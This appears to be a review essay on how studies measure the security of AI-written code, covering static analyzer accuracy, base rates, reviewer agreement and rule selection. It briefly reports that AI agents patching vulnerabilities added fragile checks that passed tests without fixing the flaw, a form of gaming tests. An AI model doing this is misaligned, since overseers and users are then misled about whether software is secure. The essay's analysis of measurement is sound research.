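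An attack can also miss the flaw it was meant to find. The agent may have made the same mistake in a different function that the old input never reaches, or the test environment may lack a setting the attack needs. Chen and colleagues' proofs are especially likely to miss flaws because each one targets an error in code that a particular person wrote, and the agent writes its own version of that code.

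Tests are even less reliable when agents can run them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 repair six vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. In some attempts, the agent had a script that reproduced the attack and could use it to check its work. The agents often blocked only some of the ways to reach the flaw, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. A study that relied on the same script would count these vulnerabilities as fixed. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by hiding their tests until the agent has finished.

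Requiring an exploit or a failed test also takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues started with 4,993 vulnerabilities, all with verified ways to reproduce them, and ended with 105 tasks. Ordinary commits come with no exploit. If an expert needed only an hour to attempt one for each of the 22,687 security findings of Liu and colleagues, the job would take more than 11 working years. Starting from published CVEs avoids that work, but the count then depends on which projects people examine and which flaws they choose to disclose, so a popular project with many security researchers will look worse than an obscure one that nobody has checked.

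### Exploits written by AI

Supporters of the exploit standard can reply that its errors are mostly missed vulnerabilities. If the controls work, a successful attack is almost never a false alarm, so the number of successes is a minimum count of the vulnerabilities present. Exploits also take less effort to produce than before, because AI systems can now do much of the work. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists a system in which several agents turn CVE entries into verifiable exploits, and another that writes proof-of-concept attacks with help from program analysis.

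A model that writes an exploit is also easier to check than one that reviews findings. Someone has to repeat the analysis to check a model's judgment that a finding is false, but anyone can run an exploit on the baseline, the changed version and a safe version, and at least one of those runs will usually expose a mistaken claim.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, show what this can look like on real software. They selected open-source applications whose first commit showed signs of an AI agent and whose commits and lines were each at least 90% agent-written. The baseline for such software is close to an empty folder, which makes attribution much easier. They audited a random sample of 200 web applications that were online.

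| Stage | Reports remaining |
|---|---|
| Four AI audits of each application | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and checking that AI commits introduced the flaws | 2,125 |
| After an AI agent tested whether an attack was possible | 1,287 |
| After review by two people | 1,186 |

At the third stage, an agent traced whether a user's input could reach the flaw and looked for checks along the way. It then tried to build a harmless probe that would trigger the flaw in the live application. The human reviewers accepted 92% of the candidates it sent them, far better than most of the AI reviewers in the previous section managed. But that figure doesn't measure how many of the 838 discarded candidates were real. Requiring harmless probes also limits the evidence, since nobody can safely demonstrate on a stranger's website that an attacker could delete all its data.

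The audits took 128 hours of computing time and 2.85 billion tokens (word fragments that language models process), or about 40 minutes and 14 million tokens per application. That is practical for a sample of agent commits but expensive for hundreds of thousands. A study could draw a random sample of introduced findings, have a model attempt an exploit for each, and run every exploit on both versions. The study would still miss vulnerabilities the analyzer never reported, such as the OpenClaw flaw, unless the model also searched the diffs itself.

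Failed attempts would then be less of a problem, because researchers can estimate how often the model fails. They could test the model on vulnerabilities already known to be exploitable in similar projects and record the share *p* that it exploits. If it then succeeds on *x* of the sampled findings, the estimated number of exploitable ones is *x*/*p*. With 30 successes and a *p* of 60%, the estimate is 50. This estimate is accurate only if the known vulnerabilities are about as hard to exploit as the new ones, and they may be easier, particularly if the model's training data included published exploits for them. If the model's true success rate on the new findings were only 30%, the 30 successes would imply 100 exploitable findings.

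## How often scanner verdicts match the truth

The three views disagree most directly about how often analyzers' findings are right. Counting findings automatically makes sense if analyzers are usually right or their errors are predictable. Otherwise, somebody has to check the findings by reading the code or attacking the program. Two studies from 2026 measured analyzers' accuracy by comparing their verdicts on model-written programs with hand labels, security tests or exploits.

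### A nearly correct total from unreliable verdicts

Firouzi and Ghafari checked 1,080 GPT-4o solutions by hand, ten for each of 108 Python tasks. The model had already criticised and revised its own code, but 39% of the samples still contained the weakness their task targeted. The last three columns of this table give numbers per 100 samples, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Vulnerable and flagged | Secure but flagged | Vulnerable but missed |
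|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 0.52 | 0.54 | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| CodeQL | 0.67 | 0.34 | 13 | 7 | 26 |
| Semgrep and CodeQL agree | 0.76 | 0.30 | 12 | 4 | 27 |

Semgrep flagged about 40 of every 100 samples, close to the 39 that were vulnerable. But 19 of the 40 flags were wrong, and it missed 18 of the 39 vulnerable samples. The totals were close because the number of false alarms happened to be about the same as the number of misses. Only 65% of Semgrep's verdicts on individual samples matched the reviewers' labels.

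This balance holds only near one base rate. With recall *r*, specificity *s* and base rate *b*, an analyzer flags this share of samples:

flagged share = *rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)

Semgrep's recall here was 0.54, and it wrongly flagged about 32% of the secure samples. If 10% of the samples had been vulnerable, an analyzer with these error rates would have flagged 34% of all samples. If 70% had been vulnerable, it would have flagged 47%. The vulnerable share would be seven times as high, but the flagged share would rise by less than half. Automated counts would still show the direction of the change, as their supporters argue, but would greatly understate its size.

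CodeQL flagged only 20% of the samples, about half the true rate, but its flags were more reliable. Firouzi and Ghafari report that 61% of its verdicts were right. A tool that never reported anything would have scored the same, because 61% of the samples were secure. CodeQL probably did better than this, since its precision and recall imply about 68%. The two figures may differ because the calculations treat findings about other weaknesses differently. Both tools often reported weaknesses that the task wasn't about, and nobody checked those reports.

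The last row of the table gives some support for requiring agreement between tools. Precision rises to 0.76, and recall is only slightly lower than for CodeQL alone. But recall is still just 0.30, and the tools mostly found the same flaws. If their detections had been independent, both tools would have flagged about 18% of the vulnerable samples (0.54 × 0.34) instead of 30%. Semgrep flagged nearly nine in ten of the vulnerable samples that CodeQL found, and both tools missed about 42% of the vulnerable samples.

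### Flagged programs and the rest

Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on programs written by three models, and counted a program as flagged if either tool reported a problem. To judge whether the programs were secure, they used exploits for BaxBench and security tests for SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 coding tasks based on common weaknesses. They used a language model as the judge for RiskyPy, which includes only tasks where Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution.

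The table covers only programs that worked, and leaves out the smallest model. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 41.0 | 34.3 | 38.6 | 32.4 |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 37.3 | 68.0 | 41.5 |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 62.0 | 3.5 | 75.0 | 4.2 |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1 | 5.4 | 80.0 | 5.3 |
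| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 45.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 | 93.8 |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 58.0 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 81.0 |

A precision of 80% sounds good, but 81% of all the programs in that row were insecure, so picking programs at random would have done just as well. Precision therefore has to be compared with the base rate. With *q* as the share of programs flagged,

precision / *b* = recall / *q*

Both sides equal the analyzer's flag rate on insecure programs divided by its flag rate on all programs. A value of 1 means a flag carries no information. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, the value is about 1.3 for Semgrep, 1.7 for CodeQL and 1.9 for samples that both tools flag. In the table above, it ranges from 0.94 to 1.21.

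DeepSeek's model on BaxBench has the lowest value. Its percentages come from 166 working applications, 57 of them flagged. Exploits succeeded against 22 of the 57 flagged applications (38.6%) and 46 of the other 109 (42%), so the applications without a finding were slightly more likely to be exploitable. The sample is small and comes from three runs of the same tasks, so the flags could be somewhat better than chance. They could also point to flaws that the exploits didn't test. Still, a strong link between findings and exploitable flaws should have shown up here.

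On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers' main problem is missed flaws. Of 347 working programs by DeepSeek's model, about 215 failed a security test, and the analyzers flagged nine of those 215. Recall ranged from 4.2% to 5.6% across the three models. Many of the weaknesses in these tasks have no telltale pattern in the code, so an automated count would miss nearly all the insecure programs.

The analyzers' 93.8% recall on RiskyPy is weak evidence of accuracy because they flagged 89.6% of all the working programs. Flagging that many at random would have caught about 89.6% of the insecure ones. The creators also chose tasks that had produced findings, so high recall was to be expected.

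These results make it hard to justify counting each Semgrep or Bandit finding as one vulnerability. They don't cover CodeQL, which Lunghi and colleagues left out because it was too slow for their main experiment.

### Why analyzers flag safe code

The most frequent finding on BaxBench was Semgrep's warning about servers that listen on all network addresses. This setting can expose a developer's test server to strangers, but the BaxBench servers ran in containers and needed it for the tests to reach them.

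Semgrep's rule worked as designed, but the finding was a false alarm and had no bearing on whether the server handled passwords or file names safely. The rule probably accounts for most of the flags on DeepSeek's BaxBench programs. Semgrep flagged about 86 of the 252 programs, and the rule fired in 78 of DeepSeek's runs when Lunghi and colleagues fed the findings back to the model. If an agent added such a server to a project, a before-and-after scan would record an introduced finding because the agent had followed its instructions.

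Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, looked for the causes of false alarms in large projects. They ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects, each with a known vulnerability, picked the ten queries that raised the most false alarms, and reviewed 50 false alarms from each.

| Main cause | Share of 500 | Example |
|---|---|---|
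| The query missed a check or other constraint | 36.6% | Apache Jena deletes a folder named in a web request, but first confirms that the name belongs to a registered dataset |
| Attackers can't reach the code | 29.4% | Apache Tika builds a database query from text in an offline evaluation tool |
| The query misjudged whom to trust | 27.6% | Apache Kylin uses a value from a web request in a file path, but only administrators can send the request |
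| The query misread how the code releases a lock | 5.0% | Apache RocketMQ releases the lock in a block that always runs |
| The destination is harmless | 1.4% | Apache NiFi writes the data to an internal stream, not to a web page |

In most of these cases, CodeQL had correctly found the pattern described in the query, but the code was safe because of some fact about the project that the query didn't check. The researchers rewrote the queries to recognise such facts, which removed 82% of the 500 false alarms but only 16% of all the reports from those queries. Many of the fixes apply to just one project. A study of thousands of repositories has to use general rules, so it will keep most of these false alarms.

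The ten queries also missed most of the known vulnerabilities, finding only seven (8.6%) of the 81 they should have been able to detect. CodeQL had complete projects to analyze here, so the short, isolated samples in Firouzi and Ghafari's study can't be the only reason for its low recall there.

### Flaws that match no rule

An analyzer may report nothing because the code is safe or because no rule matches the flaw. In *SECDRIFT*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested whether mentioning an industry, such as healthcare, in a prompt changes the security of the code that a model writes. Bandit and Semgrep found nothing in six of the nine tasks, so the researchers read 15 programs from each of the six to see whether the code was safe or the tools had missed flaws.

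| Target weakness | Vulnerable programs out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 14 |
| Weak cryptography | 7 |
| Predictable random numbers | 2 |
| SQL injection | 1 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 0 |
| Passwords written into the code | 0 |

Of the 90 programs, 24 were vulnerable and 63 were secure. The other three, all from the SQL task, never ran a database query, so they couldn't contain the target weakness. When the analyzers reported no vulnerabilities, they were correct for certificate checks but wrong almost every time for cross-site scripting.

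The analyzers may well have missed more vulnerable programs than they flagged. If every task yielded about the same number of programs, the six tasks produced roughly 2,800. If 24 in 90 of these were vulnerable, the analyzers missed about 740 vulnerable programs, compared with the 515 they flagged across the whole study. The sample is small, so the true number of missed programs could be from about 500 to 1,000.

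In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page that other people open. Some of the programs built the page by putting a visitor's text into an ordinary Python string, and they sanitized the text on only some code paths. A person can tell from the HTML tags that the string will become a web page, but an analyzer needs a rule for that, and probably another that marks the function's argument as untrusted. Some of the weak cryptography was password hashing with SHA-256, as in the Llama patch described earlier. A rule that searches for broken functions such as MD5 misses this because SHA-256 is suitable for other purposes.

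In other cases, the flaw is that a line is missing. Consider this constructed example:

```python
@app.post("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>/delete")
@login_required
def delete_invoice(invoice_id):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,))
    return redirect("/invoices")
```

The function doesn't check that an invoice belongs to the customer deleting it, so any logged-in customer can delete other customers' invoices by changing the number in the URL. The injection rules correctly find nothing, because the function passes that number to the database separately from the query. The same function would be fine in an accounting program where every employee may delete invoices, so no analyzer could determine from this code alone whether it is vulnerable.

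Some rules look for missing protection, but they tend to raise many false alarms. One of the ten CodeQL queries in the Java study reports request handlers that may lack protection against forged requests from other websites. It raised 287 alerts unrelated to the known vulnerabilities, and all 50 reports that the reviewers read were false alarms.

Rule-based scanners can also miss flaws in business logic. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test by DryRun Security, a company with its own code-scanning product. Three agents built a web application and a browser game in 30 pull requests, and DryRun's product reported 143 security issues. All three agents had the game's server accept scores and balances from the player's browser without checking them, so a player could presumably claim any score. Such code contains no dangerous function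 that a rule could match. The agents also wrote code to limit how often someone can send requests, but never connected it to the application. A search for the limiter would find this code, which might make the application look protected.

These numbers are claims by a vendor, DryRun, which did the counting with its own product and benefits if readers conclude that pattern-based scanners aren't enough. Its explanation of why those scanners miss such flaws is still plausible and fits the invoice example.

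Analyzers can also miss a flaw when the code uses a library that their rules don't cover. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that could run outside code received over an insecure connection. Some of CodeQL's queries for such flaws looked for functions from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but the program checked certificates with Windows functions, so the queries found nothing. The same can happen when an agent uses a new or obscure package.

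Faulty checks are even harder for scanners to handle. Firouzi and Ghafari give an example in which GPT-4o wrote a pattern to keep a web redirect on `example.com`. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` might get past it, because browsers treat the part before the @ as a user name and go to `evil.com`. Neither CodeQL nor Semgrep flagged the code. This is the reverse of the Apache Jena false alarm, where CodeQL ignored a sound check. To avoid both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms, an analyzer has to work out what each check allows, rather than accept or ignore them all.

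An agent can also introduce a vulnerability by deleting a check. In the constructed diff from the second section, removing two lines let visitors read files outside the reports folder, and a taint rule could still report the file access. If the agent had instead deleted an ownership check from `delete_invoice`, the analyzer would have found nothing in either version. Comparing the code would show the deletion, but differential scanning misses it because it compares only the findings.

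*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) shows that static analyzers miss some exploitable flaws. Bandit and Semgrep found nothing in 654 of 1,355 Python files from three security datasets. One AI agent then proposed possible flaws in those 654 files, and another tried to exploit them by running the code. The exploits worked in 83 files (12.7%). Six of the confirmed flaws were missing authorization (CWE-862), which neither analyzer reported in any of the 1,355 files.

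The 12.7% figure can't be applied to ordinary code, because most of the confirmed flaws (106 of 120) came from RedCode, a set of deliberately risky programs. The same small model, GPT-5.4 nano, also both proposed the flaws and judged the exploits. Some of the exploits are weak evidence of a flaw. Every proposed flaw involving predictable random numbers was confirmed, often only because the program used an ordinary random-number generator, which may be harmless in a game.

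These gaps seem typical of static analyzers. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 static security analyzers and found that most cover only a few weaknesses and that the vulnerabilities they detect are rarely exploitable.

### How far experts agree

All these error rates depend on knowing which programs are vulnerable. In three of the studies, two people independently labelled the same programs, and their agreement varied widely between studies.

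| Study | Question for the reviewers | Programs labelled by both | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Does the code contain the one weakness that its task targets? | 108 | 0.94 |
| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran | Is the code secure, vulnerable to the target weakness, or unable to contain it? | 90 | 0.62 |
| Lunghi and colleagues | Does the code contain any vulnerability that is exploitable in the context of the task? | 50 | 0.36 |

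The two experts in Lunghi and colleagues' study had seven and eight years of experience, yet they agreed on only 33 of the 50 programs (66%). One labelled 30 programs secure and the other only 17. If they had assigned these numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on about 47%:

0.60 × 0.34 + 0.40 × 0.66 ≈ 0.47

Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered, (0.66 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.36.

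The two experts differed mainly in strictness. In 15 of their 17 disagreements, the same expert was the one who called the program vulnerable. One expert labeled 40% of the 50 programs insecure and the other labeled 66%, so an analyzer that flagged every program would have a precision of 40% or 66%, depending on whose labels the study used.

The model judge that Lunghi and colleagues used for RiskyPy agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable stand-in for a typical expert, but it doesn't show whose verdicts were correct. The RiskyPy figures are therefore less certain than those for BaxBench, which depend on whether an exploit worked.

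Asking about one named weakness probably explains much of the higher agreement in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. It is easier to decide whether a program contains SQL injection than whether it contains anything an attacker could use. Differences in the programs and reviewers may also have contributed. Even with a named weakness, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran disagreed on 15 of their 90 programs, mostly over cross-site scripting and weak cryptography, where they had to decide how much protection was enough.

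Semgrep's verdicts differed from the labels of Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers on about a third of the samples. Disagreement among the reviewers can't explain this, because they almost always agreed with each other.

Whether a finding counts as a vulnerability also depends on whom the reviewer considers a possible attacker. In the Java study, the Apache Kylin finding is a false alarm because only administrators can send the request. In the SWE-bench study described earlier, which has the same lead author, the reviewer assumed that an attacker could control the input to any function. Under that rule, the Kylin finding might well count as a vulnerability. Both rules are defensible, and more than a quarter of the false alarms in the Java study involve this kind of judgment, so a precision figure needs to come with the rule the reviewers used.

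A reviewer of an agent's commit usually has to judge whether the code has any weakness at all, since nobody knows in advance which one to look for. Agreement in such a review may be closer to 0.36 than to 0.94. Asking about one weakness at a time would make the labels more consistent, but reviewers would miss any flaw that wasn't on their list.

### From whole programs to diffs

Most of this evidence comes from complete programs that a model wrote in response to a prompt. The study by Charoenwet and colleagues is older and covers human developers, but it comes closest to scanning diffs. They traced published vulnerabilities in 92 C and C++ projects back to 815 commits that contributed to them, then ran five analyzers, including CodeQL, on the code at each commit. They counted a function as vulnerable if both the contributing commit and the later repair changed it.

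In a study by Charoenwet and colleagues, the best analyzer, Flawfinder, raised at least one warning in a vulnerable function for 52% of the commits with such functions. The five analyzers together did so for 78%. These figures count every warning in the right function, whatever it was about. When the researchers read 400 of the warnings, they found that only 7% matched both the actual vulnerability and its line, 76% matched neither, and the rest matched one. An automated count could therefore flag the right commit because of a warning unrelated to its vulnerability.

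The study didn't subtract the findings in each commit's parent, so some of the warnings may be older than the commit. All the commits had contributed to a vulnerability, so the results can't show how often analyzers flag harmless ones. Each vulnerability took 2.5 commits on average to create, so there may be no single responsible commit for a before-and-after scan to identify.

Error rates measured on whole programs don't necessarily apply to diffs. Semgrep wrongly flagged about a third of the secure samples in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, but it reported a new security finding in only 1.7% of the 302,579 commits studied by Liu and colleagues. Its false-alarm rate on those commits must therefore be below about 2%, even if every finding was wrong. Even so, if only one commit in 1,000 introduces a vulnerability, a false-alarm rate of 1.6% would make at least 94% of the flagged commits false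 alarms.

Subtracting the baseline should help by removing old false alarms, but matching errors can bring some of them back as new findings. It isn't known which effect is larger, or how often analyzers detect flaws caused by new code calling old code, as when the new web page passed a visitor's text to `download`. Benchmarks with short, self-contained programs contain few such cases.

Some of this could be measured with existing material, because Chen and colleagues identified the commits that introduced the vulnerabilities in their 105 tasks. Running several analyzers on each commit and its parent would show how many of these vulnerabilities appear as new findings, at least for memory errors in C and C++. Measuring false alarms would take more work, because someone would have to read a random sample of ordinary agent commits, including many in which the analyzers found nothing.

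## How much the reported rate depends on the tool and its rules

Analyzers miss different flaws and raise different false alarms, so two researchers can scan the same code and report very different rates. The first version of the SWE-bench study described earlier, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee's *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025), gives an idea of the difference. It lists each tool's count before the vote for patches by Llama 3.3 and by developers on the same 21,294 issues.

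| Analyzer | New findings, Llama 3.3 | New findings, developers | Llama's count divided by the developers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 323 | 9 | 36 |
| CodeQL | 62 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Bandit | 1,055 | 1,348 | 0.8 |
| All three added together | 1,440 | 1,398 | 1.0 |

A researcher who used only Semgrep would conclude that Llama is far more dangerous than the developers, while one who used only Bandit would conclude that it is slightly safer. CodeQL's difference is only 21 findings, which might be due to chance, especially if the findings cluster in a few patches. Adding the tools' counts doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Bandit produces 73% of Llama's total and 96% of the developers'.

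The paper's prose has different Bandit counts from its table, 1,383 for Llama and 1,055 for developers, which would make Llama look worse by that tool too. The table's figures are almost certainly correct, because they add up to the totals of 1,440 and 1,398 that also appear in the prose, and 1,383 is Bandit's count for a different system, OpenHands.

Test files may explain why Llama does better than the developers under Bandit, since many Python tests consist largely of the `assert` statements that Bandit reports. Sajadi and colleagues collected all the files that developers changed in each pull request, which would normally include tests. They gave Llama only the files changed by the developers' fix, which SWE-bench keeps separate from the tests. If so, the developers looked worse than the model because Bandit reports a statement that is harmless in tests. The paper doesn't break the raw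 counts down by rule, so this is a guess.

A rate from one tool can't be reliably converted into another tool's rate, because the ratio between tools isn't stable. Semgrep reported five times as many findings as CodeQL on Llama's patches, but CodeQL reported more than four times as many as Semgrep on the developers' patches. On the samples that Firouzi and Ghafari checked by hand, Semgrep flagged twice as many as CodeQL.

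### The same programs, 1% or 36% insecure

The differences can be just as large when a single model writes all the code. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran CodeQL, Bandit and a third analyzer, Bearer, on programs written by seven models. One of their two task sets was BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python tasks designed to test whether code works rather than whether it is secure. On these tasks, 99% of GPT-4o's programs were secure according to CodeQL, 75% according to Bandit and 64% according to Bearer.

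Dai and colleagues also tested methods meant to make models write safer code. One of these, PromSec, keeps revising the code and the prompt until a scanner such as Bandit finds nothing. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's programs that each analyzer flagged, with and without PromSec. SecCodePLT+ is a set of 1,201 security-related Python tasks.

| Analyzer | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench with PromSec | SecCodePLT+ | SecCodePLT+ with PromSec |
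|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Bandit | 25.2 | 25.5 | 19.7 | 16.0 |
| Bearer | 36.1 | 31.4 | 24.9 | 22.2 |

On BigCodeBench, PromSec had no effect on security according to CodeQL, improved it according to Bearer and slightly worsened it according to Bandit. On SecCodePLT+, with two smaller models, DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, PromSec improved security according to Bandit but worsened it according to Bearer. PromSec can use Bandit's findings while it works, so an improvement measured by Bandit may partly reflect code fitted to Bandit's rules.

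CodeQL's very low rate probably has to do with the tasks, which ask for single functions. These usually have no caller to supply the user input that CodeQL's default queries look for. In one example from Dai and colleagues, a function runs `subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])`, and CodeQL reported nothing, even with its extended rules for command injection. They count this as a missed vulnerability, but the task was to run a backup script supplied by the caller, so any correct solution has to run it. Whether that is a vulnerability depends on who can choose the script.

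The models tested are old. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were the only commercial ones, and Dai and colleagues chose small, early versions of the open models to match previous papers. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents. The disagreement between the scanners is more likely to apply to current agents' code, because it comes largely from the scanners' rules.

Dai and colleagues checked a random sample of programs by hand to see which scanners were right. The programs came from a Mistral model fine-tuned with another security method, SVEN. The team also had the language models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 judge the same code. The paper gives the sample size as 44, but every row of its results adds up to 42 programs, 21 of them vulnerable.

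| Judge | Flagged | Of these, false alarms | Vulnerable but missed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 (55%) |
| Bandit | 5 | 2 | 18 | 22 (52%) |
| Bearer | 15 | 6 | 12 | 24 (57%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 18 | 1 | 23 (55%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 42 | 21 | 0 | 21 (50%) |

The five tools were about equally accurate, and none did much better than random guessing, yet the share of programs they flagged as vulnerable ranged from 5% to 100%. In this sample, the reported rate mostly reflects how readily each tool flags a program. Forty-two programs from one model are a small basis for ranking the tools, but the differences in how many programs they flagged are far too large to be due to chance.

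*LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) found similar contradictions in C and C++ code. Ten models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (all old by now), each did 84 programming tasks twice, once with a plain instruction and once with one that stressed security. With the security instruction, the number of different weakness types that CodeQL found across all the models fell from 37 to 29, while the number that the commercial analyzer Snyk Code found rose from 10 to 12.

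A count of weakness types is a poor measure of security because one finding can carry several CWE labels. In the CodeQL results, four file-path labels occur the same number of times as one another within each of the 20 sets of programs. This would happen if a single query carried all four labels, in which case one flaw would add four types to the count.

The two tools also ranked Gemini and Llama 2 in opposite order. Snyk found nothing in Gemini's programs, and more weakness types in Llama 2's than in any other model's. With the plain instruction, CodeQL flagged 34% of Gemini's files, the highest share of the ten models, and 10% of Llama 2's, the lowest. Llama 2's low share may be partly due to files that didn't compile, of which it had one of the highest numbers. CodeQL couldn't analyze those files, but Shahid and colleagues still included them in the total when calculating each model's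 share.

Studies that run several tools differ in how they combine the results. Dai and colleagues call a program secure only if none of their three analyzers flags it, and by this rule about 38% of GPT-4o's working BigCodeBench programs were insecure. Sajadi and colleagues require two tools to flag the same file. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran count a program as vulnerable if either Bandit or Semgrep reports anything, which gives 515 programs. Bandit flagged all 515, so using Bandit alone would have given the same rate. Semgrep flagged 363 of them, so requiring both tools to flag a program would have lowered the rate by about 30%.

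### A few rules produce most of the findings

Researchers who all use Semgrep can still get different rates, because a few rules often produce much of the total. The next table lists the leading rules in three of the repository studies and how much of the total would remain without them.

| Study | Leading rules | Share of security findings | Findings left without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | JavaScript path joining; unsafe format strings | 59% | 9,218 of 22,687 |
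| Rabbi and colleagues | slow regular expressions | 36% | 547 of 853 |
| Baumann and colleagues | GitHub Actions version tags; JavaScript path joining | 46% | 54% of the total |

The path-joining rule flags code that uses `path.join` or `path.resolve` to build a file path from a value that might come from a user. Programs often do this, and it is dangerous only if an attacker can supply the value and nothing checks it. The format-string rule concerns text with placeholders for values. In JavaScript, an attacker who controls such text can usually do little more than forge or garble a log message, which is much less serious than running commands on the server.

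Some of these findings are surely real, so removing the two rules wouldn't give a more accurate count. But the total depends on the precision of those rules, which nobody has measured in these projects. If only 10% of the 8,677 path-joining findings in the study by Liu and colleagues were real, that rule alone would have produced about 7,800 false alarms. Manually checking 50 findings from each rule would give a rough estimate of precision for 59% of the total.

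Counting affected changes makes the rate less sensitive to a single rule than counting findings does. Nearly all the slow regular expressions that Rabbi and colleagues report are in at most 15 requests, and the remaining 17 are in at most 17 more. Removing them all would cut the total number of findings by 36%, but at most 32 of the 104 flagged requests would lose their flag. The share of flagged requests would fall from 15.4% to no less than 10.7%. The drop would probably be much smaller, since many of those requests have other findings too.

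The mix of rules can also distort comparisons between agents. Liu and colleagues report 0.103 security findings per commit for Claude and 0.045 for Copilot. All the path-joining findings, 38% of the total, are in JavaScript or TypeScript. If developers used Claude more for those languages and Copilot more for Python, Claude would have the higher rate even if both agents wrote equally safe code. Comparing the agents within each language, rule by rule, would show how much of the difference remains.

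Changing the tool can change which security problem appears most common, even if the total number of findings stays about the same. When Liu and colleagues replaced Bandit and njsscan with Semgrep between two versions of their paper, the number of findings fell only slightly, but file paths in JavaScript replaced starting other programs from Python as the most common issue. Someone choosing what to teach developers, or what to train a model to avoid, would therefore choose differently depending on which version they read.

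### Thresholds, releases and excluded files

Most analyzers assign a severity to each finding, and a study has to choose the lowest severity it will count. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that CodeQL flagged 46.4% of 7,696 files attributed to AI tools. Those findings include code quality recommendations, such as removing unused variables, so the figure is not a vulnerability rate. The choice of category matters about as much in Liu and colleagues' data, where 9.1% of commits introduced some kind of issue but only 1.7% introduced a security finding.

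Bandit has separate thresholds for severity and for confidence (how sure the tool is of a finding), and they are easy to confuse. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran describe a low confidence threshold, but the option they name appears to be `-ll`, which restricts Bandit to findings of medium or high severity. The safe version of `download` from the first section passes with that restriction but counts as vulnerable without it.

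An analyzer's release number doesn't fully identify the rules it used. Rabbi and colleagues used Semgrep 1.135.0, but the rules in Semgrep's registry can change without a new release. If the registry had added, halfway through a study, a rule that produced as many findings as the one about GitHub Actions tags, the number of findings would have risen by half with no change in how agents write code.

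CodeQL queries change too. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses a corrected version of a query set from earlier benchmarks. The corrected set has 41 queries, 29 official and 12 written for particular test scenarios. Scores from before and after such a correction aren't strictly comparable, even though both come from CodeQL.

File filters can change the reported rate by a similar amount, as with the GitHub Actions findings and OpenHands's scratch files. Two studies that use different filters can't be compared unless the same filter is applied to both.

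### How much of the spread is due to the tool

The repository studies used the same analyzer, so the choice of tool can't explain why their rates differ. The table lists some of the other choices made in three of these studies.

| Study | Rate | Semgrep rules | Files and lines counted | Changes studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1.7% of commits have a new finding | not named in the paper | changed lines of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript source, without tests, documentation, configuration or copied packages | commits with traces of five AI tools |
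| Rabbi and colleagues | 15.4% of pull requests have a new finding | default rules, release 1.135.0 | no restriction described | agent requests about security |
| Baumann and colleagues | 0.47 new findings per 1,000 added lines where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code | chosen automatically (`--config auto`) | every file the commit modified, including configuration | logged sessions of early adopters |

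Much of the ninefold gap between 1.7% and 15.4% comes from the unit. The 675 requests that Rabbi and colleagues studied contain at least 2,823 commits, or about 4.2 each. Suppose every commit has the same independent chance *p* of introducing a finding. Then a request with 4.2 commits has a finding with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^4.2 = 0.154,

which gives a *p* of about 3.9%. The gap per commit is then a little over twofold. This is a rough conversion. The true figure would be somewhat higher if a few requests contain most of the commits, and comparing a whole request with its branch point leaves out flaws that the agent corrected along the way.

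Differences in method could easily explain the remaining gap, even if neither group of agents writes worse code. Rabbi and colleagues chose requests about security, scanned more languages, and counted new findings even when they weren't on changed lines. Any of these choices could raise the rate, and their separate effects are unknown.

The rates per line and per commit may also be closer than they look. Liu and colleagues reported 7.5 security findings per 100 commits. In Baumann and colleagues' data, almost fully agent-written code had 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines. The two rates would match if an average commit added about 160 lines. That seems plausible for agents, but the studies differ in their rules and files, so a match could be a coincidence.

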